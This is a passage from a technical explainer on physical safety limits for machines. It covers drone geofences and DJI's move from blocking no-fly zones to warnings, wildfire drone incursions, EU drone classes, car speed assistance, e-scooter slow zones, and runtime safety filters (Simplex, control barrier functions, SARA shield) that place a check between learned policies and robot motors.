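| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 5 m | 55 m | 200 J |

Tripling the speed triples the distance covered during the delay but multiplies both the braking distance and the kinetic energy by nine. It makes sense to set the speed cap first, because lowering it shrinks all the other margins. In a field 200 m square, a 35 m buffer along each side leaves the drone 42% of the area to work in, while a 10 m buffer leaves 81%.

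The drone's speed limit can fall as it nears the boundary, so it has to fly slowly only there. Speed and separation monitoring slows a robot arm near a person in much the same way. With the numbers above, the drone could fly at 15 m/s when it is 35 m from the boundary, 10 m/s at 20 m and 5 m/s at 10 m.

The speed in the formula is speed over the ground. A drone flying at its airspeed cap of 15 m/s with a 5 m/s tailwind moves at 20 m/s over the ground and needs a buffer of 55 m. Fixed-wing drones need more room because they must turn away instead of stopping. At 15 m/s in a 30° bank, the turn radius is v²/(g tan 30°), about 40 m, which brings the buffer to about 52 m.

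### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI introduced its geofence in 2013, when consumer drones were new and few countries had detailed rules for them (DJI, 2025). The voluntary system was meant to keep pilots from straying into the airspace around places such as airports, prisons and government buildings.

In January 2015 a DJI drone crashed on the White House grounds. Kedmey (2015) reported that DJI would respond by disabling its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and adding no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports. DJI called the update mandatory, but most owners didn't have to install it.

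Later that year, DJI let anyone with a verified account temporarily unlock some zones, Fortune reported. The block stayed in place elsewhere. According to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone could not take off inside a no-fly zone, and one that reached the border from outside slowed down and hovered.

Wildfires were harder to geofence because they start without notice and move. The Department of the Interior's *As Wildfire Season Continues to Heat up, Interior Partners with Industry* (2016) describes a pilot project in which two airspace-mapping companies took fire locations directly from the department's reporting system and passed them on to drone pilots, partly through DJI's geofence. No-fly zones over fires usually come from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air regulator, which closes the airspace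 over large fires with temporary flight restrictions. But crews control 98% of wildfires within 24 hours, before fire managers ask for a restriction, so a map of official restrictions would leave out nearly all of them.

DJI replaced the enforced zones with warnings in stages. The UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, got the new system from January 2024. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and DJI scheduled the remaining EU countries for January 2025. The change took effect in the United States on January 13, 2025, when former no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones" based on FAA data, and pilots could dismiss the warning and fly on. Owners had to connect the app to the internet and press a button to get the new maps, so some drones probably kept the old zones for a while.

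### The Super Scooper collision

On January 9, 2025, four days before the US change, a drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) describes what the drone's pilot, Peter Akemann, admitted. He launched the drone from the top of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire, flew it at least 2.5 km toward the fire and lost sight of it before it hit the plane. The plane, a Super Scooper that scoops up water and drops it on fires, had two crew members aboard. The FAA had already prohibited drone flights in the area.

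The plane landed safely with a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in its left wing. The plane was out of action for four days, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025). A judge sentenced Akemann to two weeks in prison and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution.

AIN (2025) identifies the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro. DJI was still enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States that day, so their removal can't have caused the collision. The geofence may have failed instead. *The drone pilot who took out an LA firefighting plane pleads guilty* reports that Akemann's lawyers cited reliance on DJI's geofence and "the failure of that feature" as mitigating factors. A missing fire zone, an out-of-date map or a software fault would fit that claim.

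A speed cap on the drone would have done little to protect the plane. A Mini 3 Pro weighs about 249 g, so at 19 m/s it has 45 J of kinetic energy. The crew of a plane that guides tankers over fires puts its speed at about 150 miles per hour, or 67 m/s (Avitt 2026, *Busy airspace*). At that speed, a collision with a drone of this size involves about 560 J even if the drone is hovering, so the drone has to stay out of the airspace that aircraft use.

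### Wildfire incursions before and after

US agencies count drone incursions over wildfires in different ways. The National Interagency Fire Center publishes one series. DroneDJ (2020) gives the center's figures for 2016 to 2020, SAN's *Drones forced firefighting aircraft to stop efforts 10 times in 2024* gives a partial count for 2024, and UPR's *Drone incursions over the Spokane fires are the latest example* (2026) gives the figures for 2021, 2025 and 2026.

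The Forest Service's numbers also differ. The figures for 2016 to 2020 come from the agency's *Drone Incursion Interference with Wildfire Suppression Activities on Federal Lands* (2021) and cover federal lands by fiscal year. The 2025 figure comes from Avitt, and the 2026 figure comes from *If You Fly, We Can’t* (Magill, 2026).

| Year | Interagency center | Forest Service |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 41 | 22 |
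| 2017 | 36 | 29 |
| 2018 | 28 | 19 |
| 2019 | 21 | 10 |
| 2020 | About 21 by October | 13 |
| 2021 | 23 | – |
| 2024 | 21 for part of the year | – |
| 2025 | 53 | 218 |
| 2026 | 19 by July 20 | 67 by late August |

Both counts were higher in 2025 than in any other year shown, but the timing doesn't show that DJI's change caused the increase. Of the Forest Service's 218 sightings, 184 came from the Palisades and Eaton fires, which started before the change and burned on the edge of one of the country's largest cities. The other 34 are still nearly twice the earlier average of about 18 a year.

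Detection also improved after the collision, when the FBI and local agencies formed a task force with equipment that can detect a drone as soon as someone turns it on. Avitt reports 49 detections and intercepts in a single day. Such equipment raises the count even if the number of flights stays the same. The number of fires near cities and the number of drones people own also change from year to year.

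The earlier decline is also hard to interpret. Interagency counts halved between 2016 and 2019, while DJI was enforcing its zones, but the Forest Service credited partnerships and public outreach for a drop in the incursions that halted aircraft. To isolate the geofence's effect, investigators would need to know each drone's make, software and map, and whether that map included the fire.

The harm from drone incursions at wildfires is clearer than their cause. The Forest Service counted 93 incursions from 2016 to 2020, of which 56 temporarily halted air operations and seven forced aircraft to move to another part of the fire. UPR reports that in August 2026, officials at the fires around Spokane, Washington, detected more than 21 incursions in one day and had to ground aircraft.

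### Who should enforce the boundary

DJI mainly argues that the law makes the pilot responsible for where a drone flies. In a second post in January 2025, it pointed out that regulators had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory but chose other tools. These include Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies the drone like a license plate, and LAANC, an automated system that approves flights in controlled airspace near airports.

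The enforced zones also meant that a pilot with instant FAA approval through LAANC could still have to wait for someone at DJI to review an unlocking request, which was a serious problem for emergency services. According to DroneXL (2025), Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, estimated that about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection could need both approvals. DJI's airport zones followed an international template that didn't always match the FAA's map.

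Welsh also compared drones to Cessna light aircraft, which don't stop their pilots from entering restricted airspace. But a Cessna pilot has trained for a license and will be aboard if the plane hits something, while someone can buy a drone and fly it the same day.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, opposed the change. He said there was good evidence, built up over years, that geofencing had made aviation safer, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports, wildfires* quotes posts in which he called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy" with a potentially enormous impact. DJI replied that the European rollout had produced no evidence of increased risk, though its post gives no figures.

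The disagreement is partly about which pilots cause problems. The Forest Service sorts those who fly over fires into criminal, careless and clueless. A warning can help the clueless, who don't know about the restriction. An enforced zone also stops the careless, who would dismiss a warning. Neither does much to stop a determined criminal, who can modify the drone or buy one without a geofence. Schulman's case for enforced zones is therefore strongest for careless pilots. DJI's case for warnings is strongest for professionals who have permission to fly and whom an enforced zone would delay.

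Remote ID is a weak substitute for an enforced zone because it helps officials find the pilot only after the drone has entered, and only if somebody receives the signal. Magill reports that officials couldn't identify any of the pilots behind five incursions at a fire in Oregon in August 2026. In a story UPR carried that month, a federal wildfire official said agencies were still working on ways to use Remote ID to find operators quickly. Drones under 0.55 pounds (250 g) are exempt from the requirement, CUAS Hub notes, and the Mini 3 Pro weighs just under that.

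DJI has kept its position since Schulman objected in January 2025. DroneDJ (2025) reported in November that DJI's system still left the decision to the pilot, and that the company denied making the change in response to a possible US ban on its drones.

The FAA told The Verge that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers", and its newest proposal takes the same approach. In May 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed letting operators of power plants, refineries, prisons and other critical sites apply for drone flight restrictions. It expects compliant pilots to stay away and police to tell lawful flights from unlawful ones more easily. The restriction would be only a legal designation and would not create a physical boundary or authorize the site to set up a geofence.

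Under the proposal, many commercial flights could still cross an ordinary restricted zone if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and took the shortest practicable time. The FAA put the cost at $21 million to $31 million a year if more than 9,000 sites took part. It extended the comment deadline to August 5, 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that a separate rule on routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight was still under federal review on December 3.

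### Limits built into EU drones

The EU also makes the pilot responsible for staying out of restricted airspace, but it requires manufacturers to build other limits into the drone. Regulation 2019/945 sorts drones into classes, each with its own label. These are the four that most buyers will come across:

| Class | Mass | Top speed | Height above take-off | Geo-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | 19 m/s | 120 m | Not required |
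| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 J to the head in an impact | 19 m/s | 120 m | Required |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | No general cap, but a 3 m/s low-speed mode | 120 m | Required |
| C3 | Under 25 kg | No cap | 120 m | Required |

Lighter drones may fly closer to people. A C0 drone may pass over a bystander, though not over a crowd, while a C3 drone must stay 150 m from residential areas. The rules therefore tie the pilot's permissions to the limits the manufacturer builds in, which is close to least privilege.

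The two ways to qualify for C1 are not equivalent. A 900 g drone has 80 J of kinetic energy at 13.3 m/s or after a fall of 9 m, and 162 J at its permitted top speed of 19 m/s. Part of that energy would go into breaking the drone or pushing it aside, so less would reach the head, but nobody has to measure how much if the drone is light enough. Even 80 J is about 150 times what a hand absorbs at ISO's contact limit. The 80 J limit is for rare accidents and would be far too high for a machine that touches people routinely.

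C2 is the clearest example of how a speed cap lets a drone fly closer to people. The pilot normally has to keep a C2 drone at least 30 m from bystanders, but with the 3 m/s mode switched on, the distance can drop to 5 m. With the delay and braking from the buffer calculation, a drone at 3 m/s travels 2.4 m before it stops. That leaves a margin of 2.6 m, but a satellite position can be off by 5 m, so the pilot has to judge the distance by eye. Slowing from 15 m/s to 3 m/s also cuts a 4 kg drone's kinetic energy from 450 J to 18 J.

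Geo-awareness is weaker than a geofence. The drone must accept up-to-date map data on restricted zones and warn the pilot of a possible breach, or when the drone's positioning is too poor for the function to work, but it doesn't have to stop. If a manufacturer adds automatic blocking, it must not make the flight unsafe, and the pilot must get a clear message that it is active. DJI's switch to warnings was therefore compatible with EU rules.

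The EU does require enforcement for C6, a more specialized class. These drones may fly beyond the pilot's sight under set conditions, where the pilot can't see them well enough to correct them. They must therefore have a means of staying inside a keep-in zone, a volume programmed before the flight.

### Speed limits that a driver can override

EU rules for cars also favor warnings over blocking. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to include intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which determines the local speed limit from a camera that reads signs, a digital map or both. Manufacturers choose whether ISA responds to speeding with an alarm, a vibration, pressure from the accelerator against the driver's foot or a reduction in engine power.

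The driver can override ISA by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch it off until the car next starts, so it isn't a physical limit. Heavy trucks in the EU have a physical limiter that holds them to 90 km/h. It is stricter than ISA, and also simpler, because a single cap for all roads needs no camera or map.

Drivers can override intelligent speed assistance (ISA) partly because it is sometimes wrong. To pass the approval test, it needs to show the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance driven. If the camera on a highway reads the 30 km/h sign on an exit ramp, a hard cap would slow the car sharply in front of fast traffic. A driver may also need to speed up to get out of danger.

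Obeying the limit can make a large difference. Suppose a driver takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². From 30 km/h the car stops in 13.3 m. From 50 km/h it needs 27.7 m, and it covers the first 13.9 m before the brakes come on. The faster car would therefore still be going 50 km/h when it hit a pedestrian 13.3 m ahead, where the slower car would have just stopped.

In British trials between 2004 and 2006, 79 people each drove a car with overridable ISA for six months, with the system active for the middle four. Lai and Carsten's 2012 analysis found less extreme speeding and less variation in speed. But drivers tended to override ISA on the roads where it was probably most needed, and the drivers who stood to gain most from it overrode it most.

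New York City has tested a version on its municipal vehicles that actively limits speed but lets drivers briefly override it with a button. An evaluation by the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center found a 64% drop in the share of time that drivers spent more than 11 miles per hour over the limit. City employees may be less inclined to override the system than private owners, so the result may not carry over to family cars.

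Carsten and Tate estimated in 2005 that Britain would have 20% fewer injury crashes and 37% fewer fatal ones if no vehicle could exceed the speed limit. They modelled a mandatory system, so their figures aren't a forecast for the EU's system, which drivers can override.

### Slow zones for rental e-scooters

Rental e-scooters are the most common road vehicles with speed caps that depend on location. The scooter reports its position, and when it enters a slow zone, its controller reduces the motor's power. The rider can't override the cap, and the rental company can change the zones overnight without recalling the scooters.

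In November 2021 Paris and its three rental companies capped about 15,000 scooters at 10 km/h in some 700 zones, such as the areas around schools and parks. The cap elsewhere was 20 km/h. Halving the speed cuts kinetic energy to a quarter, from about 1,540 J to 390 J for a rider and scooter weighing 100 kg. The city's argument over scooters, which was also about clutter and parking, continued. In an April 2023 referendum with a turnout below 8%, 89% of voters chose to end scooter rentals, which stopped that September.

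Evidence on injuries is hard to interpret because cities often introduce several measures together. Helsinki lowered its speed caps in 2021 and also stopped rentals on weekend nights, when many riders are drunk. Injuries fell afterward, but the drop can't be attributed to the lower caps alone.

A scooter slow zone needs a wide buffer around the place it protects. Suppose scooters must slow from 20 km/h to 10 km/h before they reach a school gate. If a scooter takes 5 s to register that it has entered the zone, because its position updates slowly or has to go through the company's server, it travels 28 m in that time. It then has to slow gently, since sudden braking could throw the rider, and at 1 m/s² this takes another 12 m. With 5 m of position error, the zone should begin about 45 m before the gate.

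A buffer that wide can cover the next street, where a scooter that suddenly slows may have a car behind it. Storing the map on the scooter and checking position every second would cut the total to about 22 m. On a steep hill, gravity can push the scooter past the cap even with the motor's power cut, unless the controller applies the brakes. Private scooters are usually outside the system.

### Old maps and wrong positions

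Any limit that varies by location can fail if its map is out of date. A new fire, a moved speed-limit sign or a temporary school entrance takes time to appear on the map, and the machine then needs a connection to download the change. An update can also remove a limit, as DJI's did. A machine can check the age of its map and fly or drive more slowly if the map is too old, but this won't reveal a fire that nobody has reported. A fixed speed cap still helps in that case because it doesn't depend on the map.

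Tall buildings block some satellite signals and reflect others, which can make a receiver's calculated position wrong by tens of meters. A jammer can drown out the signals. The drone can then estimate its position from its motion sensors, but small errors build up quickly. If an accelerometer reads 0.02 m/s² too high, the position is off by 1 m after 10 s and by 36 m after a minute, which is more than the 35 m buffer. The software should therefore widen the buffer as uncertainty grows, and land the drone or bring it to another safe state before the buffer runs out.

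False signals are more dangerous than lost ones because the receiver may report a wrong position with no sign of error. In 2016, navigation apps near the Kremlin began placing their users at Vnukovo airport, about 30 km away. Analysts suspected that the purpose was to ground drones, many of which have geofences around airports. An attacker could also use false signals to make a drone inside a forbidden zone register as outside it. The drone can compare its satellite position with data from its motion sensors and camera and treat a sudden jump of 30 km as a fault, but a slow drift of a meter every few seconds is much harder to detect.

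A consumer drone's geofence generally has no performance level, so its owner has no stated failure rate to compare with that of a robot arm's safety function. That may be acceptable for filming a holiday video, but a site where one drone getting through would be a disaster needs protection that doesn't depend on the drone.

### Exceptions for emergencies

Emergency services sometimes have to enter the places that a geofence protects. Avitt reports that the Forest Service flew 2,483% more drone missions at fires in 2025 than in 2019. A geofence that blocked every drone near a fire would stop crews from using them to find hot spots.

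DJI's manual review was too slow for emergencies, but giving every fire department a permanent unlock would be too broad, since a lost or stolen drone would keep it. It would be better to approve the department in advance and let an authorized person unlock one zone in seconds. The unlock should cover only the incident area, expire after a few hours and leave a record. The drone should keep its height and speed limits unless the job requires otherwise.

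Unlocking a geofence also removes the protection that kept the drone away from other aircraft, so someone has to coordinate their flights. Fire managers do this by assigning heights and times to their own drones and planes. If the drone loses contact with its pilot, its fallback route has to avoid those aircraft too, because the usual straight line home might cross a water bomber's path.

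## Placing a filter between a learned policy and the motors

A speed cap or a geofence limits one quantity, and the machine usually stops or slows sharply when it reaches the limit. These interruptions become a nuisance with a learned policy, which generates new motions several times a second, some slightly too fast or too close to somebody. A safety filter sits between the policy and the actuators and corrects only the unsafe commands, so the machine can often keep working.

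### A policy, a monitor and a backup

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, such as a learned policy;
- a simple safe controller, which can do little except get the machine out of trouble;
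- a monitor that decides which of the two controls the machine.

Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on critical equipment and to update control software while it was running. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists early uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics. One later version runs the monitor and the backup on a separate chip. *S3A* uses Simplex to protect a system whose main controller is infected with malware.

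The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region, where nothing bad has happened yet, from a smaller recovery region, from which the backup can always keep the machine safe. If the packing arm is moving toward the bench's midline at 1 m/s, every position short of the midline is in the safe region. The recovery region ends 20 cm before the midline, because the arm needs that distance to stop.

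A second learned policy would make a poor backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicating learned components gives limited protection because they tend to share faults. For example, two policies trained on the same pictures could both mistake the same hand for a carton flap, while a routine that brakes the arm cannot make that mistake.

The monitor is harder to keep simple. Comparing a position with a boundary is easy, but judging whether someone is about to step in front of a machine is not. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that a monitor that must decide under uncertainty may itself need machine learning. Showing that the monitor is safe would then be at least as hard as showing that the policy is.

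### Automatic recovery in aircraft

Aviation has the best-known working example. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce run time assurance, its general name for this kind of protection. The untrusted controller here was a human, but the same arrangement works for a neural network.

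In 2017, the standards organization ASTM International published F3269, its first standard on run time assurance for unmanned aircraft. The standard follows the Simplex design, and a 2021 version allowed other kinds of filter. It allows several backups side by side, such as one each for avoiding other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones. Two backups can then command different maneuvers at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most critical danger first, so it might cross a geofence while climbing away from the ground. A robot arm has a similar conflict if it should back away from a pinned hand but somebody is standing behind it.

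For certification, the main advantage of a filter is that engineers don't have to verify it again each time somebody changes the policy, which matters a great deal if developers retrain the policy every month. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the policy itself. They advise against a filter where a simple controller could do the job, because the filter adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker. If every item and carton were identical, the packing arm could run on an ordinary program and would not need a filter.

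False alarms can also lead people to switch a filter off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch Auto GCAS off after a single unnecessary pull-up. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They had pilots dive toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to time the automatic maneuver. The system acts only when less than 1.5 s remain before it would be too late to recover. Factory workers may likewise switch off a filter that keeps stopping a robot arm for no visible reason.

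### Deriving the barrier function filter

A Simplex monitor chooses between two commands, so a policy that asks for slightly too much speed gets full braking. Near the boundary the monitor can also flip back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out the actuators. A filter built on a control barrier function (CBF) instead makes the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the theory, which takes six steps:

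1. Write the machine's state, such as its positions and speeds, as x, and the command as u. The state changes at the rate ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the motion the machine would have with a zero command and g is the effect of the command.
2. Choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The safe set is every state where h(x) ≥ 0.
3. The machine can leave the safe set only by crossing the boundary. It stays inside if h never decreases there, which means ḣ ≥ 0 whenever h = 0. The mathematician Nagumo proved this in the 1940s. The rule is awkward for a controller, because it has no effect until the machine is already at the boundary.
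4. Apply a looser condition everywhere instead: ḣ ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive number called the gain. The machine may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. Integrating the condition gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), which never falls below zero.
5. By the chain rule, ḣ = ∇h·(f + gu). This is linear in u, so at any moment a flat boundary separates the allowed commands from the forbidden ones.
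6. Send the motors the allowed command that is nearest to the policy's command u_p:

minimize ‖u − u_p‖² subject to ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −γh

Step 6 is a quadratic program, an optimization problem that computers can solve quickly. The function h is a control barrier function only if every state has at least one allowed command. The theory permits other increasing functions of h in place of γh, but the linear form is common. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses it throughout.

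With one condition and no limit on the motors, the program has an exact solution. Let b = gᵀ∇h, and let s = ∇h·(f + gu_p) + γh, which is the margin by which the policy's command meets the condition. If s is zero or more, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise it sends u_p − sb/‖b‖², which moves the command just far enough to meet the condition.

If something pushes the machine out of the safe set, h becomes negative and the condition requires h to increase, so the filter steers the machine back in.

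### An arm approaching a wall

Suppose an arm is at distance d from a wall and the policy commands its approach speed v. Distance shrinks at the rate of approach, so ḋ = −v. The safe set is d ≥ 0, so h = d. With a gain of 2 per second, the condition ḣ ≥ −γh becomes −v ≥ −2d, or

v ≤ 2d

At 0.1 m from the wall, the cap is 0.2 m/s. If the policy outputs 0.8 m/s there, the filter sends 0.2 m/s, the nearest allowed command. At 0.4 m or more, 0.8 m/s passes unchanged. Commands to move away from the wall also pass unchanged. If the policy keeps outputting 0.8 m/s toward the wall, the remaining distance halves every 0.35 s once the arm is within 0.4 m, and the arm never touches the wall.

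The gain determines how late and how hard the filter acts. When the arm is moving at the capped speed v, it has to decelerate at γv. With a gain of 2 and a starting speed of 0.8 m/s, that is at most 1.6 m/s², well within the 5 m/s² that the packing arm's brakes can supply. With a gain of 10, the filter would not act until the arm was 8 cm from the wall, and would then need 8 m/s², which is more than the brakes can supply.

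The example also assumes that a new speed takes effect at once. Suppose somebody switches the filter on when the arm is already moving at 0.8 m/s, 10 cm from the wall. The arm covers 8 cm during its 0.1 s reaction time and hits the wall at about 0.66 m/s, although the filter commanded 0.2 m/s. Real motors change an arm's acceleration, so the function h has to include speed. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a car driving at a wall. In effect their function is

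h = d − v²/2a

which is the distance that would be left after braking at the rate a. With a = 5 m/s² and 10 cm to go, the highest safe speed is 1 m/s, or 0.62 m/s after allowing for the reaction time. The simple cap of 0.2 m/s is therefore quite cautious at that distance.

When a filter enforces several conditions at once, the optimization may have no solution. One condition might require the arm to brake harder than its motors can, or two people might approach from opposite sides. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that identify in advance the states where a solution always exists, but only for systems with linear equations. A robot arm's equations are not linear, so its filter also needs a backup, usually braking, for when the optimization fails.

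Barrier functions have also reached aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes putting them on the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

### Checking a way to stop before every step

A wall stays where it is, but a person can move in any direction at any moment. Reachability analysis deals with this by calculating a set that contains every state a system could reach within a given time. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a filter on it for a six-jointed arm working at a table with a person. They call it a shield, and it works as follows:

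1. The policy picks a new target position for the joints, for example five times a second.
2. The shield plans a path to the target. Much more often, for example 250 times a second, it considers the next small step along that path.
3. To that step it appends a braking trajectory, which follows the same path and ends at a standstill.
4. It calculates the space that the arm would sweep through during the step and the braking, and all the space that any part of the person could occupy in the meantime.
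5. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, the arm follows the last braking trajectory that passed the check.

The space the person could occupy grows quickly with the time the arm needs to stop. If the arm takes 0.3 s to stop, a hand moving at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 48 cm of its last measured position, plus the measurement error. Thumm and Althoff enclose each part of the arm and the person in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, so that checking for overlap is quick.

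The proof of safety is by induction. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some moment it has a verified braking trajectory. If the next step passes the check, the arm takes it, and the check has also verified a new braking trajectory from the end of that step. If the next step fails, the arm follows the braking trajectory it already has and comes to rest. That trajectory is still valid because the earlier check allowed for everywhere the person could have gone since. The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop, no matter how long it runs or what the policy proposes.

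The guarantee is the same as in speed and separation monitoring (SSM), so somebody can still walk into a stationary arm.

The shield is a form of Simplex in which the braking trajectory is the backup and the overlap check is the monitor. Because the shield checks each trajectory during operation, nobody has to prove beforehand that the planner always finds a good one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16s never collided, even though the neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

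### How SARA shield allows contact

Stopping before every possible touch takes up a lot of time when a person works within arm's length. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) describes an earlier contact mode that allowed a touch but first slowed the arm to 5 mm/s. At that speed, the arm would take 20 s to move 10 cm.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, replaced that very low speed with limits on energy. Their filter, SARA shield, appends a braking trajectory to each step as before, but then applies a more permissive test. For every part of the arm, every part of the body and every short interval until the arm stops, at least one of these has to be true:

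- The two can't touch.
- They can touch, but the arm can't pin the person, and its kinetic energy is below the limit for a free contact.
- The arm might pin the person, but its energy is below the limit for a pinned contact.

If a single interval fails, the arm doesn't take the step.

The shield assumes that the arm could pin a body part against a surface, or between two of its own links, unless it can confirm at least one of four conditions. The first is that the body part can't reach the surface in time, or can't reach both links. The second is that the gap is wider than the body part, using a measurement that 95% of people don't exceed. The third is that every point on the relevant part of the arm is moving away from the surface, since a point farther back could trap a hand even while the nearest point retreats. The fourth is that the robot's design keeps the two links from closing on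 anything.

Two stacked hands could fill a gap that is too wide for one hand to fill. The shield therefore treats body parts that could touch each other as a single part with their combined thickness and the lowest of their energy limits.

The energy limits depend on the shape of the tool as well as on the body part. These are the values for the hand and chest, in joules:

| Shape that makes contact | Hand, pinned | Hand, free | Chest, pinned | Chest, free |
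|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Edge | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

In one test, Thumm and colleagues calculated an effective mass of about 4.3 kg for their robot arm. At 4.3 kg, an edge must slow to 0.10 m/s if it might pin a hand, but can move at up to 0.42 m/s if the hand is free to move away.

The table allows a wedge to hit a free hand with four times as much energy as a blunt surface because the two limits are based on different kinds of harm. The blunt limits are ISO's and are meant to prevent pain, whereas the limits for sharper shapes come from experiments on skin damage, so a blow from a wedge could stay within its limit and still hurt. Those experiments used substitutes for human skin, and Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves like dewclaws, the small claws higher up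 an animal's leg.

SARA shield's limits for blunt contact are too strict because they count all of the arm's kinetic energy, while a free hand absorbs only part of it. For a blunt 4.3 kg arm and a free hand, the shield allows about 0.48 m/s, while ISO's collision formula would allow about 1.4 m/s.

### How much work the arm gets done

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks in the robot's workspace: stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling parts of a robot. Each person did each task for three minutes, for a total of 30 trials. The robot stood still during the recordings. The researchers then simulated it moving back and forth between two points on the table under each safety method, and measured how much of its motion it completed compared with a robot with no safety method.

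The table gives the averages for a blunt tool. The last column shows whether the method is provably safe under Thumm and colleagues' assumptions about sensors, people and the robot.

| Method | What the arm does | Motion completed | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed SSM zone | Stops if anyone is within 1.17 m of its base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Constant speed cap | Never exceeds 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
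| Dynamic SSM | Stops at the last moment that avoids contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Reduced-speed zone | Slows to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of its base | 64.5% | No |
| Reflected mass | Adjusts its speed to its effective mass | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield without contact classification | Treats every contact as pinned | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | Applies separate limits to pinned and free contacts | 92.6% | Yes |

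The two methods that rely on 0.25 m/s fail the last column because even a light robot can injure someone with a sharp tool at that speed. The reflected-mass method fails because it assumes the person stands still. The 2022 shield uses dynamic SSM, so most of the improvement since then comes from allowing gentle contact, which raised the figure from 59.2% to 82.3%. Distinguishing pinned contacts from free ones added another 10 percentage points.

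The fixed zone did badly because the participants spent the whole time close to the robot. In a cell that people enter twice a day, it would lose much less time, and this simpler method may be the better choice. The 30 trials came from only six people, so they are weaker evidence than trials with 30 people would be. Still, SARA shield beat every other method in every trial, except for one trial against the reflected-mass method.

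People may behave differently around a moving robot, so Thumm and colleagues ran SARA shield and dynamic SSM on a real Schunk arm with an edged tool while a person did the same tasks beside it. SARA shield completed 93.7% of the motion and dynamic SSM 55.9%, both close to the simulated results.

### The force and pendulum tests

To test pinned contacts, the researchers drove the arm into a force-measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tested four tool shapes against five body parts, five times each. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. The researchers calculated the force limits for the sharper shapes from the energy limits, because ISO gives no force limits for those shapes. For an edge on a hand, the formula gives √(2 × 75,000 × 0.02), or about 55 N, compared with about 270 N for a blunt surface.

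For free contacts, the robot arm struck a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, at five energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 J. The height of the swing showed how much energy the pendulum had received, which was below the limit every time. This is good evidence about the energy a person's arm would receive, but weaker evidence that the shield held the robot's own energy to the limit, because a pendulum takes up all of a robot's energy only if the collision is perfectly elastic and the masses match. At higher speeds the pendulum received much less than the limit, and Thumm and colleagues suspect their collisions were not elastic.

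No person took part in these collisions. In the force tests, the researchers entered the position of the imaginary body part manually, so the tests check the energy calculation but not the sensors that would have to find a real hand.

### What happens when an assumption fails

The proofs hold only under certain assumptions, and a filter generally can't detect by itself that one of them is false.

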